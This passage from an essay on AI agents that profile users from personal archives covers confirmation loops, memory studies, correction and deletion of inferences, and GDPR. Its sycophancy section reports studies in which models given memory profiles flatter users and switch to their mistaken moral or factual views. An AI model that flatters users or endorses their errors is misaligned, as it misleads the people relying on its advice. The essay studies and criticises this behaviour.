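It isn't enough to justify booking the hotel. Forty of those hundred people would get the wrong hotel, and if each mistake costs £50, the expected loss is £20 per person, whereas asking costs £1. A more extreme score doesn't help much. If Ruth scored two standard deviations above average, the agent would still be wrong about 26% of the time. To bring the chance of error down to 2%, where a £1 question stops being worth asking, she would need a score more than six standard deviations above average, which almost nobody reaches.

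If Ruth has booked six hotels herself and all six were on back streets, that direct evidence is much stronger than any trait score. The agent should use weak inferences to order a list or choose which question to ask first, and leave the choice to her.

### How a guess can confirm itself

Even reordering a list can do harm if the agent later treats Ruth's choices from that list as new evidence of what she prefers. Suppose she went to an Italian restaurant six times and a Thai one four times before she had an agent. The agent infers that the Italian place is her usual and books it forty times in a row. She goes along with it because both are fine and changing the booking is a nuisance. The Italian share of her history rises from 60% to 92% (46 meals out of 50), although the agent has learned hardly anything about what she would choose.

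This also undermines the rule for asking. If a mistake costs £5 and a question costs £1, the agent should ask whenever its chance of error is above 20%. At the start, the chance was 40%, so the agent should have asked. After forty bookings the chance appears to be 8%, so the agent would conclude that it no longer needs to ask.

Gan and colleagues show how this can happen in a very simple program. They wanted an agent to learn which of several tools a user prefers, such as which app to order coffee from. One version of the agent keeps a table of how often each tool has satisfied the user and always picks the one with the highest success rate. An untried tool has a success rate of zero, so once one tool has succeeded, the agent never tries another unless the user names it.

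Their second version adds a bonus for uncertainty and picks the tool with the highest total:

score = estimated success + bonus for uncertainty

The bonus is large for tools the program has rarely tried and shrinks with each use, so the program keeps testing alternatives until it has reason to stop. In tests with simulated users, Gan and colleagues found that combining local statistics of this kind with a language model that only checked for explicit instructions worked better than the written memory most agents use. They acknowledge that noisy feedback can keep the statistics from settling on what the user prefers. Ruth's feedback would be noisy, since she may eat a mediocre pizza without complaining.

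The agent can reasonably experiment on Ruth's behalf with coffee, but it should ask her about donations and anything else costly. It should also label each event in her history as an unprompted choice, a suggestion she accepted or a decision she left to the agent. Her own choices and corrections should count fully, while a booking she merely failed to cancel should count for very little. If the agent occasionally shuffles its lists, it can find out whether she picks the quiet hotel because she likes it or because it is listed first.

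### Flattery and irrelevant details

A profile can also distort answers that shouldn't depend on who is asking. One form of this is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with users or flatters them when it should disagree.

Jain and colleagues tested for it with real chat histories. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for their everyday questions, sending 90 each on average. The researchers then gave five models these histories and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The figures below show how often three of the models failed to suggest that the person had done anything wrong, and how much that changed with each kind of history.

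| Model | No history | With the student's chats | With a memory profile made from the chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

The memory profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain part of its larger effect. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either kind of history. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable even after conversations that had nothing to do with the student, so some of the effect may come from having any long history.

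A larger test used invented people but separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages containing claims that a model shouldn't simply endorse, each aimed at a particular persona. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that persona just before the message raised inappropriate agreement in all fourteen models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21 for GPT-4o Mini. A different persona's profile made little difference. When a long series of maths and science questions came between the matching profile and the message, the effect fell to about 2 points.

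Some newer models seem less likely to flatter users, but the way a memory system stores conversations can undo that. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, had language models write conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morals. They counted how often a model that had answered a related question correctly switched to the user's wrong answer. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 6% of the time when it could read the whole conversation, but 41% of the time when it saw only what the memory system Mem0 had stored. On science and medicine, the rate rose only from about 1% to 3–4%.

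The cause seems to be what the memory system leaves out. If Ruth says she owes her brother nothing and the assistant points out that he paid for their father's care, the system may store only her half of the exchange. Bensal and colleagues tried three remedies and checked whether each one made the model worse at recalling facts from long conversations.

| Version of the memory | Switched to the user's wrong moral answer | Recall questions answered correctly |
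|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| With a warning that memories may be mistaken | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| With the assistant's replies processed too | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Replaced by a summary of the conversation | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summary worked best and didn't harm recall. But it couldn't reconcile new information with old summaries, so Bensal and colleagues expect it to get worse as a history grows, which is a serious limitation for a lifetime's archive. When Mem0 processed the assistant's replies, it often recorded the user's mistake and the assistant's correction together, as if the user held both views.

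A summary can also make things worse, as the memory profiles in Jain and colleagues' study did. This may be because a profile describes only the user, while Bensal and colleagues' summaries preserved both sides of a conversation. *PersistBench*, a 2026 test of stored memories, distinguishes three ways a description of the user can mislead a model. The model may repeat her beliefs, affirm her image of herself or defer to her claimed expertise. An agent that reads in Ruth's profile that she translates drug leaflets might accept her mistaken idea about a dose.

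Memory also leads models to mention irrelevant personal details. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 1,700 items built around the conversations of 20 speakers. It also tests for flattery and for answers that keep returning to the same few facts. Adding memory lowered the models' overall scores by 26% to 61%. Part of that drop was inevitable, because a model with no memory has no personal details to mention. But GPT-4o Mini's score for resisting false statements also fell by about half.

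Hu and colleagues found that memory systems retrieved something even when nothing stored was relevant, and that models then gave each retrieved word more than twice as much attention as each word of the question. Filtering or compressing the memories helped only partly, and often made useful personalisation worse.

It is therefore best to leave the profile out for some questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest doing so when a task calls for factual correction or disagreement. If Ruth asks whether she treated her brother unfairly, the agent should give the model both sides of their correspondence but not a description of her as someone who values independence.

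## Letting people see, correct and refuse the profile

Ruth can't object to her agent's description of her as someone who values independence if she doesn't know it exists. Most of the profiles in the studies so far existed only in researchers' files. But many people already have something like a profile in the notes a chatbot keeps about them, and researchers have read a sample of these notes.

### What ChatGPT stored about 80 people

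In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (ACM Web Conference, 2026), Dash, Wu and colleagues analysed ChatGPT data that 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, had requested from OpenAI and donated. ChatGPT had stored a total of 2,050 memories for 65 of them.

ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without an explicit request. The researchers identified requests by words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed a few. But Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* found that an even smaller share of memories came from requests, only 0.6% of 12,112 memories from 766 people.

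GPT-4o labelled 28% of the 2,050 entries as containing personal data, as European law defines it, and 7% as containing especially protected data, most often about health. These figures are approximate, because its labels matched the researchers' own only 74% of the time on a sample of 100. It also labelled 52% of the entries as containing psychological information. These labels were more reliable, but the category is very broad. Nearly three quarters of these entries recorded a "desire", which could be any preference or goal, and only 14% recorded an emotion. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) reproduces a viral post saying that the study had caught ChatGPT secretly profiling every user, a claim that goes far beyond these results.

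One participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." That is probably true, but the participant could have been making a playlist for someone else. GPT-4o compared each stored entry with the user's history and rated this one "weakly supported". Overall, it rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of that 9% may have been based on uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to.

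Dash and colleagues also measured the share of each memory's words that appear somewhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. The average was 84%, but they describe this as 84% of the memories being directly grounded in what users wrote. The average fell to 47% when they looked only at the message that had triggered the memory. Shared words don't show that a claim is true, and "User likes Nirvana" could easily score well.

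The study covered the saved memories that ChatGPT wrote during conversations, a feature launched in 2024. OpenAI has since changed the system, so the study's percentages may not apply to the 2026 version. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, that version combines details from many chats in the background and shows the user a summary. Users can correct the summary in their own words, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may omit details and that the sources shown under a reply may not include everything that shaped it.

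### An entry that Ruth can correct

Suppose the agent's memory contains this sentence: "Ruth is anxious about money and values financial security." It presents a trait and a value as a single fact, and Ruth can't tell where it came from or whether it is meant to describe her now or ten years ago. Here is a better entry, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Ruth may worry about money when she has little work |
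| Status | Inferred; she has never said this |
| Evidence for | Notebook, 9 January 2022: "Did the accounts again before bed. They balance. Still couldn't sleep." Five similar entries, 2019–2023 |
| Evidence against | Message to her sister, 3 February 2022: "Money's fine, stop asking." |
| Confidence | 65%: 13 of the last 20 guesses of this kind matched answers she gave before seeing them |
| Not established | That she would give up independence for security |
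| Used for | Listing cheaper hotels first since March |
| Expires | January 2027, unless newer writing supports it |

The dated passages let Ruth see what went wrong. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 ChatGPT users some inferences from their own chats, each linked to the messages behind it. The software had taken a detail in a job advertisement that one participant pasted in as a fact about that participant. It had recorded another participant's one-off request as a habit. Ruth's agent might likewise conclude that she has asthma from a drug leaflet she translated. She would then need to mark the leaflet as someone else's words, not just delete the asthma, so that the agent also withdraws everything else it inferred from the leaflet.

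Some memory systems already separate what a person said from what the system inferred about them. *EverMemOS* (2026) describes one that stores explicit facts and implicit traits in separate fields and tracks conflicting evidence.

The confidence figure shouldn't come from the model's own estimate. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave twelve models three facts about each of 150 mostly invented people and asked for texts such as a dating profile or a description of the person's apartment. Another model judged that between 35% and 49% of each model's claims were stereotyped or made up. These tasks encourage invention, so the rate for an ordinary profile may be lower. But when the models checked their own claims, one small model flagged 13%, while the judge flagged 49%. The models that flagged the fewest of their own claims as unsupported tended to make the most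 unsupported claims, although twelve models are too few to be sure of this. Each model was moderately good at ranking its own claims by how well supported they were, so its estimate can help decide which entries to check first.

Deleting an entry should also undo its effects. In ChatGPT, selecting "Don't mention this again" leaves the source in place. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact completely to clear it from the memory summary, saved memories, chats, files and connected apps. Ruth's agent would also have to withdraw any conclusions it drew from the entry, put its hotel lists back in their old order, and stop treating her choices from the reordered lists as evidence that she likes cheap hotels.

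Even after a person deletes a claim from her profile, the system could reread the same notebook and infer the same thing again. To prevent this, it has to keep some record of her refusal. A broad record, such as "infer nothing about money", reveals less than the deleted claim did. If a developer has trained a model on the archive, deleting an entry doesn't remove what the model learned. Keeping the profile outside the model makes deletion much easier.

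People want other remedies besides correction and deletion. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study rated 215 inferences and found 22 inaccurate and uncomfortable, and another 15 accurate but uncomfortable, such as details of one participant's unpublished research. An accurate entry needs no correction, but a person may want to restrict who can use it. Participants also wanted some inferences to expire, because they were useful only for a single task.

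### Why Ruth's agreement proves little

The same participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate. That figure may overstate the software's accuracy, because people readily accept descriptions of themselves. In the experiments in *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, everyone answered personality questions and received the same vague report, supposedly based on their answers. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the algorithm's accuracy at 6.71 on average. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports that people found fictitious AI predictions more valid when they were positive.

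A specific claim with quotations is harder to accept automatically, but the quotations can also change what people think of themselves. Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, had 20 employees of one organisation rate their own communication style and then compare their ratings with a model's, which were based on 90 days of their meeting transcripts and chats. In 411 reviews of individual characteristics, participants adopted the model's rating 31 times, moved partway towards it 42 times and rejected it 142 times.

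Some participants had good reasons to change their minds, such as the one who remembered tense meetings after reading the excerpts. But the model rated people's preciseness about 1.7 points higher on a five-point scale than they rated it themselves. After reading examples of their own structured messages, one participant said, "maybe I'm just a little harsh on myself". This participant may have been fairly correcting their self-rating or responding to flattery. In Yun and colleagues' study, explanations of wrong scores similarly persuaded some participants.

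A small calculation shows how little agreement can be worth. Suppose half of the entries about Ruth are true, and she accepts 90% of the true ones and 70% of the false ones. The share of accepted entries that are true is then

(.5 × .9) / (.5 × .9 + .5 × .7) = .56

Her agreement raises the chance that an entry is true only from 50% to 56%, while her rejection lowers it to 25%, so her objections are more informative. The agent could estimate how often she accepts false entries by mixing in a few written about an invented person, if she agrees to the test beforehand and the agent removes the false entries afterwards.

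Ruth shouldn't have to prove an entry false to stop the agent from using it. Even if she is wrong about herself, the agent should follow her instruction.

### Facts she never wrote down

Ruth may have deliberately left a subject out of her writing, but software could still infer it from other clues. *Language Models Model Us* describes a test in which GPT-3.5 read about 300 words from each of several hundred dating profiles and guessed facts about the writers.

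| Fact | GPT-3.5's accuracy | Always choosing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 86% | 50% |
| Ethnicity | 82% | 60% |
| College education | 79% | 56% |
| Age, under or over 30 | 66% | 53% |
| Sexual orientation | 67% | 93% |

In an earlier run, excluding profiles that contained words indicating the writer's gender reduced accuracy on gender only from 90% to 88%. Ruth therefore couldn't protect a secret just by deleting the sentences that mention it. The model was also wrong about the sexual orientation of a third of the writers. If an agent acted on such guesses, it could expose some people's private lives and spread false claims about others.

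GPT-3.5 is an old model and dating profiles are unusually personal, so these figures don't indicate how well a current model would do on an archive. But an archive has far more clues, and some of them are in other people's messages.

Surprise makes such inferences more disturbing. Monteiro and colleagues' participants rated their comfort with intrusive inferences at 3.17 out of 5, on average, when the inferences were unsurprising, and at 1.74 when they were surprising. One participant was shocked that the software had inferred she might be socially isolated. Ruth should therefore be able to rule out subjects such as health, sexuality and religion before any program reads her archive, because if she can object only afterwards, the program will already have drawn the conclusion and she will have read it.

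### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, covers most of this. Article 4 defines profiling as automated processing of personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person", including health, interests and personal preferences. A company that infers Ruth's values from her email is clearly doing that. The regulation doesn't ban profiling, but the company needs a legal basis for it, such as her consent. (Ruth pays in pounds, so she would probably come under Britain's own version, which began as a near-copy.)

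Article 15 gives people the right to know whether an organisation is processing data about them and to receive a copy. They can also ask why it has the data, who receives it and how long it will be kept. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used this right to get their ChatGPT data, including the 80 in Dash and colleagues' study. In the 2017 *Nowak* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, so the right should cover opinions about Ruth as well as facts. But Article 15 doesn't explicitly give her a right to see which passage led to which inference.

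People can have inaccurate data corrected under Article 16 and, in certain circumstances, have data erased under Article 17. A claim such as "65% likely to worry about money" is awkward to correct, because Ruth might not worry about money and the estimate could still be a reasonable reading of her notebooks. Article 16 also lets people complete their data by adding a statement of their own, which may suit such cases better.

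Article 21 gives people an absolute right to object to profiling for direct marketing, and a qualified right in some other cases. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It would probably apply if a lender's software refused Ruth a mortgage because of her profile, but probably not if software used her profile to order a list of hotels. Article 9 prohibits the use of especially sensitive data, such as health, religion or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that this protection also covers data from which someone's sexual orientation can be deduced.

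### Correspondents and the dead

Ruth's consent doesn't cover her sister, whose messages make up half of their correspondence. Garimella found that 703 of the 12,112 ChatGPT memories (5.8%) contained identifying information about people other than the user, such as children's ages, spouses' employers and the behaviour of former partners. These people have no practical way of knowing the entries exist, so they can't ask to have them removed. GPT-5 labelled the memories, and Garimella calls the analysis a first pass. The problem would be much larger in an archive that contained letters written by other people.

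The regulation exempts purely personal or household activities, so Ruth can reread her sister's messages, or search them on her own laptop, without needing a legal basis. A company that processes the messages for her doesn't get that exemption. Under Article 15, giving someone a copy of their data must not harm the rights of others.

The agent needs the messages from Ruth's sister to understand Ruth's replies, but it should not build a profile of her sister, and it should store a fact about her only when a task requires it. If her sister writes that she is thinking of leaving her husband, the agent does not need to remember that to book Ruth's train. If her sister asks Ruth to keep certain messages from the agent, Ruth should be able to exclude them and any of her own replies that repeat what they say.

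The dead have less protection, because Recital 27 of the regulation excludes them and lets each country set its own rules. A French law of 2016, for example, lets people leave instructions about keeping, deleting and sharing their data after they die. Living people mentioned in a dead person's writing keep their own rights.

Jenny's letters at least appeared under a false name. After Ruth dies, whoever inherits her archive could use software to profile her or to build a digital twin that answers in her voice, and she couldn't correct either. She should leave separate instructions about reading the archive, profiling her from it and imitating her. She might happily let a niece read the notebooks but hate for a program to give the niece advice as Aunt Ruth. If she leaves no instructions, relatives have a weaker claim to imitate her than to read the archive or profile her, because an imitation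 would attribute to her things she never said.

### How detailed a profile should be

The main argument for a detailed profile is better service. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for help with a trip to Singapore, and ChatGPT already has information about their wildlife photography, their need for strong air conditioning and their liking for quiet dinners. That example is promotional, but Shang and colleagues offer some independent support. Their participants compared replies written on their behalf without knowing how each was produced. They ranked the reply based on the inferred profile first 42.5% of the time, the generic reply 32.5% and the reply based on their own questionnaire answers 25%. The profile-based replies also drew on excerpts from participants' real conversations, which may account for much of their advantage.

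A profile can also help people understand themselves. One participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study compared the inferences to a journal and said they revealed patterns that rereading the chats had not. Such inferences may be valuable even when some are wrong, as long as the person treats them as suggestions to check.

But a profile detailed enough to be useful to Ruth is also useful to other people. Participants rated their comfort with the chatbot company using an inference at 3.75 out of 5, compared with 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on a person's behalf. They were regular ChatGPT users, mostly at ease with AI, so other people may be warier. Harmless details also become revealing when combined. In Garimella's example, a city, an employer and job title, and a pregnant wife's first name might together identify someone in a couple of searches.

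Ruth can have most of the benefits without giving the agent everything. She could keep a detailed profile where only she can read it, and let the agent see just the entries a task needs. To book a hotel, it needs to know that street noise keeps her awake, but not what she thinks of her brother. If she refuses a profile altogether, the agent should still work, though it would have to ask her more questions. She could avoid some of them by writing down, in her own words, that she wants a room at the back.
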